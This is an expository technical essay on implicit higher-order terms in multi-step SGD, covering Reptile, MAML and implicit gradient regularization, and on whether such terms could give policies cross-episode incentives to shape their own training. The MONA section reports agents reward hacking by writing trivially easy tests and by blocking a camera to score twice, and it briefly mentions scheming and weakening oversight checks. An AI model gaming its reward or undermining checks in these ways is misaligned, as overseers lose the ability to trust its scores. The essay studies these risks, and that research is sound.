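# Implicit higher-order terms in multi-step stochastic gradient descent, and whether they reward policies for shaping their own later updates

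## Gradient steps, later updates and the question to be answered

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It changes a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a small sample of data. The formula for one step involves only the error on the current sample. But because each step starts where the last one ended, several steps in a row take the parameters to a slightly different place than they would reach if every step were computed from the same starting point and the results were added together. In a number of settings this difference has a regular pattern, as if training were also optimising a quantity that nobody wrote into it. If an agent's behaviour affects what it will learn from next, this extra quantity might favour behaviour whose only benefit comes from its effect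 on later training.

### Losses, gradients and batches

The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on some data. Its gradient, g, is the vector of first derivatives with respect to θ. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. If the parameters shift by a small vector d, the gradient changes by about Hd.

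Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is expensive. SGD instead draws a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), computes the gradient of the loss on that batch alone, and makes the update

θ ← θ − αg

where α is the learning rate, usually a small number. Then it draws another batch and does the same again. Crude as this looks, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe the stochastic gradient method as traditionally central to large-scale machine learning, a setting in which conventional gradient-based techniques typically falter.

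### Two steps, expanded

Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two successive batches and θ₀ the starting point. Let g₁, g₂, H₁ and H₂ stand for the gradients and Hessians of the two losses at θ₀. The first step leads to

θ₁ = θ₀ − αg₁

For the second step SGD needs the gradient of L₂ at θ₁, which is no longer the starting point. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, gives

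gradient of L₂ at θ₁ = g₂ + H₂(θ₁ − θ₀) + O(α²) = g₂ − αH₂g₁ + O(α²)

where O(α²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as α² when α gets small. The second step multiplies this gradient by −α, so after two steps the parameters sit at

θ₂ = θ₀ − α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁ + O(α³)

The second-order term is α²H₂g₁. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive the same expansion for any number of steps. Their method, Reptile, takes several steps on one task before moving to the next, and they use the expansion to explain why it works.

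In a one-parameter example, let L₁ = ½θ² and L₂ = (3/2)(θ − 1)², with starting point θ₀ = 2 and α = 0.1. Then g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and H₂ = 3. The first step moves θ to 1.8, where the gradient of L₂ is g₂ − αH₂g₁ = 2.4, so the second step ends at 1.56. If both steps had used gradients from the starting point, θ would have ended at 1.50. The gap of 0.06 is α²H₂g₁. Comparing real steps with the same number of steps that use gradients from the starting point is called the frozen-gradient comparison.

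With α = 0.01 the frozen steps cover 0.05 and the gap is 0.0006, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks the movement tenfold and the gap a hundredfold. The effect can still matter over a long run, because k steps contain k(k − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and each pair contributes a term. The total grows roughly as (αk)², so cutting α tenfold and taking ten times as many steps to travel equally far leaves a gap of about the same size. As Nichol and colleagues note, the expansion is only good while αk is small. Part of the gap would appear even under gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows when the steps become infinitely small, because the gradient changes along that path too. The size and meaning of the "extra" movement therefore depend on what the steps are compared with.

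There is a second Hessian-times-gradient product that looks almost the same and that plain SGD does not contain. Suppose a designer wanted to choose the starting point θ₀ so that the loss on the second batch would be low after the first step. The designer would differentiate L₂(θ₀ − αg₁) with respect to θ₀, remembering that g₁ also depends on θ₀, and would get

g₂ − αH₂g₁ − αH₁g₂ + O(α²)

The product H₂g₁, the curvature term, is the change in the later gradient caused by the earlier step. The product H₁g₂, the shaping term, appears because changing θ₀ also changes the first step. It gives credit for making that step reduce the second loss more. Some meta-learning methods, which train a network to learn quickly, deliberately differentiate through the update. Ordinary training computes the gradient of L₂ at the current parameters and never differentiates through the update that produced them.

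### Policies, episodes and credit

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(a) to each action a available to an agent in its situation. An episode is a period in which the agent acts, after which the trainer scores the result with a reward r. Training should make high-reward actions more probable.

The simplest way to do this is REINFORCE. Consider an episode with a single action. The expected reward is the sum over actions of π(a)r(a). Its gradient is the sum of r(a) times the gradient of π(a), and since the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of log π(a), the whole expression is the average of r(a) times the gradient of log π(a) over the actions that the policy actually produces. The trainer can therefore let the agent act once, observe the reward, and update

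θ ← θ + α · r · (gradient of log π(a))

The sign is positive because the aim is to raise reward. The update is also an SGD step on the loss −r log π(a), with the sampled action and its reward held fixed, so the two-step expansion applies to it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that updates of this family lie along the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate reward and some limited forms of delayed reward.

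Over two episodes with actions a₁ and a₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, the parameters move, to first order in α, by α times the sum of r₁ · (gradient of log π(a₁)) and r₂ · (gradient of log π(a₂)). This sum doesn't contain r₂ · (gradient of log π(a₁)), the term needed to give the first action credit for the second reward.

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day either takes 1 point of reward for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, where each day counts as an episode. A model that gives collects far more reward over the whole run. Carlsmith tentatively reports, after talking to people who know more about reinforcement learning, that for at least some algorithms this doesn't mean training will reinforce giving.

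Under REINFORCE, a gift on Monday earns nothing that day, so Monday's update does not reinforce it. The 10 points arrive on Tuesday and multiply the gradient for whatever the agent does then. Tuesday's action had no influence on those points, so their contribution averages to zero over the actions the agent might have taken. Taking the single point is rewarded the same day, so that day's update reinforces it.

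However, what a trainer calls an episode does not determine the period over which training gives a model incentives to optimise. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. For example, predicting one token of text looks like a self-contained unit, but the training of transformer language models also favours internal computation that helps with later tokens. A cross-episode incentive, a training pressure towards behaviour that pays off in later episodes, would be another mismatch between the two.

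### Why people want myopic training

Myopic training rewards each episode, or each step within an episode, only for its own outcome. It is appealing because much of what people fear from capable agents takes more than one action. An agent that gets credit for distant consequences can learn to set up a later payoff, for instance by weakening the check that will produce its next score, and a human overseer may not recognise what the agent is doing.

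One recent version is Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which applies within a single episode of several actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the reward of the present action plus the expected rewards of all later ones. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the present action is likely to be. Any foresight the agent acquires then comes from the overseer's predictions.

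In one experiment, a language model had to solve programming problems in two turns. It first wrote test cases, which a second model graded for validity and correctness but not coverage. It then wrote the program and was rewarded according to how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward went up while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same grading but gave the first turn no credit for reward earned in the second. Measured reward was lower, but the programs were better. The difference was larger in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and so score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the data released with MONA, in which the agent cheated 91.5% of the time at the end of ordinary training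 and 0.0% of the time with MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It does not prevent cheating that takes only one action, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. It also rules out excellent strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. The protection depends on approval staying independent of results. In a loan-assessment task, the multi-step cheat came back when the team based approval on what happened after a frozen model finished the job.

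Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and current rewards, but not later ones. Their theorem concerns the objective, meaning which actions would score best under the stated reward. It does not cover the α² terms, which arise from the path an optimiser takes with finite steps. The theorem therefore leaves open what a thousand consecutive updates on a perfectly myopic objective will favour.

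### Two claims

Separating two claims is helpful because one has much better evidence than the other could have without further argument.

The first claim is that several SGD steps together optimise something beyond the loss. This holds when the extra movement follows, at least on average, the gradient of a specific function, such as the penalty on large gradients found in analyses of full-batch gradient descent. The existence of a second-order term is not enough to establish the claim, because the vector H₂g₁ need not, in general, be the gradient of any function.

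The second claim is that the higher-order terms favour policies whose behaviour shapes their own later updates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of learners that change their own future data, provides useful terms for this. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner if, even with unlimited capacity and training, the learner would not come to show the behaviour more often than chance. In the daily gift example, the incentive to give is present, but the first-order update hides it. The second claim is then that the higher-order terms make this incentive no longer hidden.

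The usual view is that higher-order terms do not reward policies for shaping their own later updates. According to the Alignment Forum post *Non-myopia stories*, gradient descent can reinforce only those properties of a model that improve performance within the same episode. This is true of the first-order part of the update, but whether it is true of the higher-order terms has to be worked out case by case. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a separate possibility, that a model already has aims extending beyond the episode and performs well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue them.

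The absence of the shaping term H₁g₂ from plain SGD is not enough to dismiss the second claim, because SGD does contain the curvature term H₂g₁, and the two terms can have the same average. Nichol and colleagues point out that when both batches come at random from the same source, either could equally well have come first, and swapping the labels turns one term into the other. Averaged over such exchangeable batches, SGD moves the parameters as though it contained both terms at half strength. But when an agent's first action alters its second episode, the batches are not exchangeable, and the two averages may differ.

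## Reptile: several steps on one task before moving to the next

In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new one from a handful of examples. One approach is to search for starting parameters from which a few ordinary gradient steps on a new task are enough. The obvious way to find them is to differentiate through those steps. Reptile, a method from Nichol and colleagues, scored about as well on the standard tests of the time as methods that do this, without differentiating through the steps itself.

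### MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wrote the aim directly into the loss. Their method, MAML, draws a task, takes a trial step on one batch from it, and measures the loss on a second batch at the point where the trial step ends. With one trial step, the quantity to minimise is the average over tasks of

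L₂(θ − αg₁)

This is the loss differentiated in the previous section, so its gradient contains both the curvature term H₂g₁ and the shaping term H₁g₂. Computing that gradient takes an extra backward pass through the network. First-order MAML skips this pass by treating the trial step as a fixed shift that doesn't depend on θ. It computes the gradient of L₂ at the parameters reached by the trial step and applies it to the original θ.

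Reptile is simpler still:

1. Draw a task.
2. Starting from θ, take k ordinary SGD steps on batches from that task, ending at θ̃.
3. Move θ part of the way there: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

The number ε is the outer step size. With k = 1, Reptile is plain SGD on the average loss over tasks, which the literature calls joint training. With ε = 1 and one task at a time, the third line merely accepts the end point, so the whole algorithm is ordinary SGD on a dataset sorted by task, with k batches from one task followed by k batches from another. Anything this version gains over joint training, it gains from the order of the data. (In the main published runs ε started at 1 and shrank to 0, and each outer update averaged over five tasks.)

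Federated averaging is a widely used method with the same structure but a different purpose. It trains one model on data that stay on many users' devices. Each device takes several steps on its own data, and a server averages the results. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, describe it as identical to Reptile except that it omits fine-tuning at test time.

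### The expected updates

With all gradients and Hessians again at the starting point, the gradient that SGD meets at its i-th step is, to first order in α,

gᵢ − αHᵢ(g₁ + … + gᵢ₋₁)

First-order MAML uses only the last of these gradients, which contains k − 1 products of a Hessian and an earlier gradient. Reptile uses all of them, since (θ − θ̃)/α is their sum, which contains one such product for each of the ½k(k − 1) pairs of steps. MAML also uses the last gradient, but differentiating through the k − 1 trial steps multiplies it by a factor (I − αHⱼ) for each step, where I is the identity matrix. That adds another k − 1 products, of the form Hⱼgₖ.

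Nichol and colleagues then average over tasks and batches. They call the average of g₁ AvgGrad and the average of H₂g₁ AvgGradInner. The table gives the direction each method subtracts from θ, omitting terms of order α² and higher.

| Method | Two batches | Expected, two batches | Expected, k batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | g₂ − αH₂g₁ − αH₁g₂ | AvgGrad − 2α AvgGradInner | AvgGrad − 2(k − 1)α AvgGradInner |
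| First-order MAML | g₂ − αH₂g₁ | AvgGrad − α AvgGradInner | AvgGrad − (k − 1)α AvgGradInner |
| Reptile | g₁ + g₂ − αH₂g₁ | 2 AvgGrad − α AvgGradInner | k AvgGrad − ½k(k − 1)α AvgGradInner |

The weight on AvgGradInner relative to AvgGrad is therefore 2(k − 1)α for MAML, (k − 1)α for first-order MAML and (k − 1)α/2 for Reptile.

MAML's two products collapse into a single quantity in the expected columns because both batches come at random from the same task and are therefore exchangeable: swapping their labels leaves every average unchanged. Hence

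AvgGradInner = E[H₂g₁] = E[H₁g₂] = ½E[H₂g₁ + H₁g₂]

By the product rule, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of the inner product g₁·g₂. So AvgGradInner is half the average gradient of g₁·g₂, and subtracting −α AvgGradInner moves the parameters in the direction that increases this inner product. (At one point the paper gives −AvgGradInner as the direction of increase, but this sign error doesn't affect the conclusion.) When the inner product is positive, a small step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, by about αg₁·g₂. So on average, Reptile favours parameters from which learning on some examples of a task helps with other examples of the same task.

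Like plain SGD, Reptile contains only H₂g₁, so this result depends on the batches being exchangeable. The claim that the method increases the average inner product also requires that the distribution of batches not depend on θ. Otherwise, differentiating the average produces terms that the update lacks. Both conditions hold when a trainer draws images from a fixed dataset.

When the order is fixed, the swap isn't available. One can always write

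H₂g₁ = ½(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) + ½(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

Reversing the batches flips the sign of the difference on the right, so a random order cancels it on average. A fixed order leaves the difference in place, and in general it is not the gradient of any function. For example, when two quadratic losses have Hessians that don't commute, the difference is a rotation of parameter space, which cannot be the gradient of any loss.

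The difference is large enough to be useful in real networks. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, computed it for pairs of datasets to predict which one a language model should train on first to get a low loss on a third. For instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step on each dataset and 73.1% of the time with twenty, compared with 50% for guessing. The language-model experiments mostly trained only two weight matrices in the final layer. They are good evidence that effects of order α² are real in language models, but they concern the part that depends on which dataset comes first, and Reptile's analysis averages that part away.

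### What the inner product contains

The phrase "gradient alignment" suggests that Reptile makes gradients agree in general. Splitting the average inner product into two parts, which Nichol and colleagues don't do, gives a different picture. Let g_τ be the average gradient for task τ, and ḡ the average over all tasks. Given the task, the two batches are independent, so the average of g₁·g₂ is |g_τ|². Averaging over tasks then gives

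E[g₁·g₂] = |ḡ|² + E|g_τ − ḡ|²

The first part is the squared mean gradient, and the second is the variance of gradients between tasks. If each batch were instead drawn independently from the pooled data of all tasks, the two batches would share only the overall mean gradient, and only |ḡ|² would remain. Task-by-task ordering therefore adds a push towards *more* disagreement between tasks. Gradients can still agree within each task. If they are large and consistent within each task but point in a different direction for each one, both the inner product within tasks and the variance between tasks are large.

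A model with two parameters can show the effect. The model outputs the product uv, whatever the input. One task has target +1 and the other −1, with losses ½(uv − 1)² and ½(uv + 1)². Training starts at u = 1 and v = 0, with α = 0.1. The average of the two losses is ½(uv)² + ½, which is at its minimum whenever v = 0, so joint training does not favor one value of u over another. But from v = 0, a single step on either task moves the output by αu² toward the target, so the model learns faster when u is larger.

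Suppose the first step is on the +1 task. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −1), so v rises to 0.1 and u stays at 1. The output is now 0.1 and the gradient is (−0.09, −0.9), so a second step on this task gives u = 1.009 and v = 0.19. Two steps on the −1 task give the same u but v = −0.19.

If the second step uses the other task instead, its gradient is (0.11, 1.1), and u falls to 0.989. Drawing a task at random for each step makes the two outcomes equally likely, so the mean of u is 0.999. The second-order term α²H₂g₁ contributes +0.01 to u when the tasks match and −0.01 when they differ, and random drawing cancels it. The remaining −0.001 is of third order. (Using each task exactly once always gives 0.989, a case that belongs with shuffled epochs.)

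The decomposition predicts the increase in u, which no term in the average loss favours. At v = 0 the two task gradients are (0, −u) and (0, u). Their mean is zero and their variance is u², so raising the variance means raising u. If Reptile averages the end points of both tasks with ε = 1, v returns to 0 after every round, while u grows slowly for a few hundred rounds and settles at √10, or about 3.16. At that value, a single step from v = 0 lands exactly on the target of either task.

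### Tests on few-shot learning

The sine-wave problem that Nichol and colleagues adapted from Finn and colleagues has the same structure on a slightly larger scale. Each task is a sine curve with random amplitude and phase, and the network must predict the whole curve from ten points. Because the phase is random, the curves average to zero everywhere, so joint training can do no better than output zero. Many parameter settings output zero and have the same average loss, but only some of them can learn a sine curve from ten points. After Reptile training, a small network fitted a new curve closely within 32 gradient steps, including in regions where it had seen no points.

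A comparison on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, isolates the higher-order terms better. Each task assigns arbitrary labels to five characters, and the network has to learn the labels from five examples of each character. Nichol and colleagues took four SGD steps per task on non-overlapping batches and varied which of the four gradients went into the outer update. Using only the first gradient amounts to joint training, and it made no progress at all, according to OpenAI's *Reptile* (2018), a summary of the work. It fails because the network can't predict arbitrary labels before seeing an example. Using only the second gradient, which is first-order MAML with one trial step, worked.

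On average, these two gradients differ only in that the second comes after a step on the same task. To leading order, the difference is −αH₂g₁, with α = 0.003 in this experiment. The method learned nothing without this small correction but did learn with it, because the average first-order gradient provided no useful signal. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the higher-order terms matter, but it doesn't show that they matter as much when the first-order gradient provides a strong learning signal, as it does in most training.

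The coefficients match only some of the finer comparisons. Two-step first-order MAML beat two-step Reptile, as expected, since it puts twice the relative weight on AvgGradInner. But with more batches, summing all the gradients helped more than using only the last one, even though the last one still puts more relative weight on AvgGradInner. OpenAI attributed this to the summed update's lower variance.

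Finn and colleagues had already found, to their surprise, that MAML performed almost as well without second derivatives. In the expansion, first-order MAML drops H₁g₂ but keeps H₂g₁, which has the same average, so it halves the useful term instead of removing it. This is a better explanation than the partial one they suggested, that networks of this kind are nearly linear locally, so their second derivatives are close to zero. Local linearity can't be the main reason, because if H₂ were negligible, the gradient after the trial step would equal the gradient before it, and first-order MAML would fail on Omniglot as joint training does.

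On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, MAML scored 48.7% at learning five new classes from one example each, first-order MAML scored 48.1%, and Reptile scored 50.0%. With five examples per class, they scored 63.1%, 63.2% and 66.0%. The networks classified all test images together and shared statistics across images. When Reptile had to classify test images separately, it scored 47.1% with one example per class and 62.7% with five. These results are from 2017 and 2018, with networks of four convolutional layers, and are of interest now only because the three methods scored so similarly. Reptile's inner loop here used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, so an expansion written for plain SGD applies only loosely.

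Two experimental findings bear on the mechanism. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the following ones, reduced performance across the board, so Nichol and colleagues switched it off. They note in a footnote that this fits their analysis, in which Reptile depends on successive steps coming from different batches, because momentum lets one batch influence several steps. In another test, first-order MAML performed much worse when the batch for its final gradient overlapped with the earlier ones, and tuning the outer step size didn't fix this. Reptile was not sensitive to the overlap. Neither finding proves much alone, because the momentum result was observed while tuning the optimiser, not in a controlled test, and the paper offers more than one hypothesis about the overlap.

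Nichol and colleagues also offer a second explanation of Reptile that doesn't assume small steps, though they ask readers to take it much less seriously. If the inner loop runs nearly to convergence, each outer update moves θ towards a nearby solution of the sampled task, and repeating this leads to a point close to the solutions of all tasks. In the uv model, both explanations predict movement towards larger u, since the solutions v = 1/u and v = −1/u get closer to v = 0 as u grows. The second explanation may be more relevant when αk is too large for the Taylor expansion to hold.

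### Whether ordinary SGD does the same

Nichol and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that SGD in general may perform a MAML-like update that improves generalisation between batches, because the expansion does not depend on the batches coming from a meta-learning problem. This might partly explain why fine-tuning a pretrained network works so well.

The suggestion is algebraically correct. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021) confirm in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* that two batches in random order produce, on average, half the gradient of the inner product of their gradients. The problem is the interpretation. When batches are drawn independently from pooled data, the average inner product is |ḡ|² and the average of H₂g₁ is H̄ḡ, where ḡ and H̄ are the gradient and Hessian of the average loss. Two steps of full-batch gradient descent contain exactly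 the same term, although full-batch descent has only one batch and so nothing to generalise between.

The term has a fairly mundane effect here. Real steps end where the slope is steeper than where frozen gradients would lead, often because they haven't gone down as far. In the previous section's one-parameter example, where the average loss has its minimum at 0.75, the real steps stopped 0.06 further from the minimum than the frozen ones. Measured against gradient flow, the same two steps show the opposite sign, a penalty on the size of each batch's gradient, as *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) derives.

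Dandi and colleagues do find a preference for agreement when they use a different comparison, between K steps of SGD and K steps of gradient descent on the average loss of the same K batches. On average, SGD also moves in the direction that reduces the variance of gradients between the batches. This result requires any sequence of batches to be as likely as its reverse, but the batches don't have to be independent.

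That result depends on the comparison run, which uses all K batches at every step. This pairs each batch with itself, and those pairs push towards larger variance. SGD on fresh batches lacks this push, so by comparison it appears to penalize variance. If SGD is instead compared with gradient descent on the loss over the whole data distribution, the two averages match at order α² and no preference for agreement remains. When the K batches make up the entire dataset, as in a shuffled epoch, the two comparisons are the same and the penalty remains.

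So the term H₂g₁ can raise the variance of gradients between tasks, lower the variance between batches, or do neither. The outcome depends on the order of the data and on the comparison being made, so the claim that "SGD aligns gradients" can't be judged true or false without specifying both.

Measurements of alignment during training give the broad suggestion little support. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, trained networks on data from several domains and found that the normalised inner product between the domains' gradients falls throughout ordinary pooled training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Reptile*, saw the same gradual fall when fine-tuning a multilingual language model on several languages at once. Any alignment from the higher-order terms was therefore too weak to prevent this fall. A small effect in the other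 direction is still possible, because some of the fall is unavoidable. At a minimum of the average of two losses, the two gradients cancel exactly, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero.

Both groups built algorithms to strengthen the effect. Shi and colleagues' algorithm, Fish, runs Reptile's loop but visits each domain once per round in random order, so every pair of steps involves two different domains. They report that it raised the normalised inner product. *Sequential Reptile* draws a task at random for each inner step. On question answering in nine languages, it reached an average F1 score of 78.5, against 77.5 for Reptile and 76.5 for ordinary multi-task training. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to an implicit reward for alignment between tasks. But when tasks are drawn independently at random, the average inner product shrinks to |ḡ|², so the gain probably has another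 source, such as the averaging in the outer update or inner runs too long for the expansion to be accurate.

There are also contrary results for Fish. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that the angles between Fish's updates and the domains' own gradients fluctuate considerably, that the domain gradients end up less correlated than in ordinary training, and that Fish does not significantly improve on ordinary training. If an algorithm designed to align gradients does so unreliably, there is little reason to expect ordinary SGD to align them. Even when gradients in a language model do align, the cause can be hard to establish. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) leaves open whether SGD's implicit bias is responsible.

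### Reinforcement learning, and credit for later updates

Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning. A simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had to run in a given direction or at a given speed, which varied between tasks. The trial steps used REINFORCE. After MAML training, the policies adapted to a new goal within two or three gradient steps, much faster than policies pretrained on all the tasks together. The pretrained policies sometimes did worse than randomly initialized ones.

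Reptile did not repeat this success. Nichol and colleagues mention in one sentence of their future work list that their attempts in reinforcement learning had so far given negative results, because joint training was a strong baseline. They give no tasks or numbers. The two groups also disagree about how good joint training is, which suggests that they used different problems. This is too little evidence to conclude that a policy needs the explicit shaping term, which MAML has and Reptile lacks.

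Results from image classification might also fail to carry over for a mathematical reason. In few-shot classification the trainer draws both batches, and the network's answers on the first cannot change which images appear in the second. The second-order term can therefore favour parameters that respond well to the data they get, but not outputs that bring about different data. A policy, by contrast, collects its own episodes. In MAML's reinforcement-learning version, the policy collects the second set of episodes after the trial step has updated it, so the two sets are not exchangeable and their distribution depends on θ. Both conditions behind the equality of H₂g₁ and H₁g₂ then fail, and Reptile's derivation no longer shows that an ordinary update gives an early action any credit for a later one.

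## Full-batch gradient descent: a penalty on the size of the gradient

The average of the second-order term depends on which batches follow one another. Full-batch gradient descent avoids this by computing every gradient on the whole dataset. There is then one loss L, with one gradient g and one Hessian H, so the products H₂g₁ and H₁g₂ both become Hg. Hg is always the gradient of a function, ½‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

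The sign is puzzling, however. Two real steps end at θ₀ − 2αg + α²Hg. Compared with frozen gradients, they have moved in the direction that makes the gradient larger. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: gradient descent behaves as though it were minimising

L + (α/4)‖∇L‖²

which penalises large gradients. (∇L is another way of writing g.) They call this effect implicit gradient regularization. Regularization is any pressure towards particular solutions beyond fitting the data, and this one is implicit because nobody adds it to the loss.

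### Backward error analysis

Backward error analysis comes from numerical analysis, where people use finite steps to approximate a continuous path. It looks for a slightly different path that the steps follow almost exactly, then studies that path instead of measuring how far the steps stray from the original.

For gradient descent the original path is gradient flow, on which the parameters move at velocity −g(θ). A step with learning rate α corresponds to following the flow for a time α. As the parameters move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. Expanding in time gives the flow's position after time α:

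θ − αg + (α²/2)Hg + O(α³)

The real step ends at exactly θ − αg. It therefore misses the flow by −(α²/2)Hg, to leading order.

Now add an unknown correction αc(θ) to the velocity, so that the parameters move at −g + αc. After time α the new flow is at

θ − αg + α²(c + ½Hg) + O(α³)

This matches the real step up to order α² if c = −½Hg. The corrected velocity is then −g − (α/2)Hg. Since (α/2)Hg is the gradient of (α/4)‖g‖², this velocity is minus the gradient of the modified loss, L + (α/4)‖∇L‖². One step of gradient descent differs from the flow on the modified loss by order α³, compared with α² for the flow on L.

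This establishes the first of the two claims, that several steps together optimise something beyond the loss, but only to this order and only relative to gradient flow. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) derives the next correction to the velocity, which is −α² times the sum of ⅓H²g and a term containing third derivatives of the loss. This correction is generally not the gradient of any function. A gradient's matrix of derivatives must be symmetric, and this one is symmetric only if H commutes with its own rate of change in the direction g, which there is no reason to expect of a neural network. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that gradient descent with momentum also has no modified loss beyond a certain order. Saying that gradient descent minimises a modified loss is therefore a good description of the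 first correction, but not exactly true of the algorithm.

### Why the two signs differ

The apparent conflict with Reptile disappears once one writes down all three end points. After k steps, or the equivalent time kα, and leaving out terms of order α³:

- frozen gradients end at θ₀ − kαg;
- real steps end at θ₀ − kαg + α²·½k(k − 1)·Hg;
- gradient flow ends at θ₀ − kαg + α²·½k²·Hg.

Real steps therefore differ from frozen steps by +½k(k − 1)α²Hg and from gradient flow by −½kα²Hg. The signs are opposite because the result of the real steps lies between the two reference points.

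The penalty arises because gradient descent updates the gradient only once per step, whereas gradient flow updates it continuously and frozen steps never update it. Gradient descent uses g, the gradient at the start of the step, for the whole step, while the flow's gradient changes as the flow moves downhill. Averaged over the step, the flow's gradient is about g − (α/2)Hg, so gradient descent uses a gradient with an extra (α/2)Hg, and this extra term is the gradient of the penalty.

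An example is gradient descent on the loss x², starting at x = 1 and taking two steps with α = 0.1. The gradient is 2x and the Hessian is 2. The modified loss is x² + (0.1/4)(2x)² = 1.1x², so gradient flow on it shrinks x at a rate of 2.2, compared with 2 for the original loss.

| Path | Calculation | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps with frozen gradients | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 | 0.600 |
| Two real steps | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.640 |
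| Flow on the modified loss for time 0.2 | e^(−2.2 × 0.2) | 0.644 |
| Gradient flow for time 0.2 | e^(−2 × 0.2) | 0.670 |

The real steps end 0.040 above the frozen ones, at a point with a larger gradient, and 0.030 below gradient flow, at a point with a smaller gradient. The formula predicts −0.040 for the second difference, and the 0.010 discrepancy comes from terms of order α³ and higher. Running gradient flow on the modified loss reduces the gap from 0.030 to 0.004.

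If the learning rate α falls while the total distance T = kα stays fixed, the gap to frozen gradients stays about the same size, but the gap to gradient flow, −½αT·Hg, shrinks in proportion to α. Only the comparison with gradient flow isolates the effect of finite step size, so it is the better test of whether gradient descent optimises something besides L.

Even so, no single step contains the penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that a full-batch step is exactly −αg, so comparing the two shows no difference. They tried to recover the coefficient α/4 from real networks, so they needed gradient flow as the reference. Approximating the flow with many small gradient steps would have introduced a smaller version of the same penalty, so they used a more accurate integration method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta.

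They trained networks with five hidden layers of 50 to 1,600 units to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Near the end of training, they took five full-batch steps from each network, measured how far each step departed from the flow, and fitted a multiple of Hg to the departures. They report that the fitted coefficient matched the predicted one. They describe this as a calibration of their method against a known answer, not as independent evidence that the penalty explains test accuracy.

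### How small the learning rate must be

The derivation discards terms of order α³, and whether that is safe depends on the curvature. For a quadratic loss one can add up the whole series. Along a direction in which the Hessian has eigenvalue λ, the exact flow through the steps of gradient descent, which Rosca works out, multiplies the velocity of ordinary gradient flow by

1 + αλ/2 + (αλ)²/3 + (αλ)³/4 + …

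The modified loss keeps only the first two terms. In the x² example, αλ is 0.2. The full sum is 1.116 and the first two terms give 1.1, so the approximation is good. The series diverges when αλ exceeds 1, so it is reasonable to require that α times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian be well below 1.

Above that limit, gradient flow on the modified loss does not describe how gradient descent behaves. For x² with α = 0.6, each step multiplies x by −0.2, so gradient descent jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. With α = 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and gradient descent diverges. In both cases the modified loss is (1 + α)x², and gradient flow on it approaches zero without crossing it.

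For general losses, Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that requires α to be below CR/M, where M is a bound on the gradient within distance R of the starting point and C is a constant that depends only on the stepping method. The gradient must also be analytic in that region, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series. Under these conditions, *some* truncated version of the series follows gradient descent extremely closely, but the best version may include many more terms than the first correction. Barrett and Dherin use the term "moderate learning rate regime" for the range in which the first correction suffices. They consider its upper limit too difficult to calculate in general and take their experiments as evidence that it covers much of the range used in practice. Their MNIST networks used ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, so the analyticity condition does not strictly hold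 for them.

In two neural network runs, Rosca compared each step of gradient descent with both flows. At most steps, the modified flow accounted for only about 10% of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow. This doesn't necessarily contradict the recovered coefficient, because the gap can have the predicted component along Hg while most of it points in other directions. Rudoler and colleagues also measured near the end of training, when the approximation may have been more accurate. But Rosca's result does mean that the (α/4)‖∇L‖² term can be correct and still leave out most of the effect of finite steps on a network.

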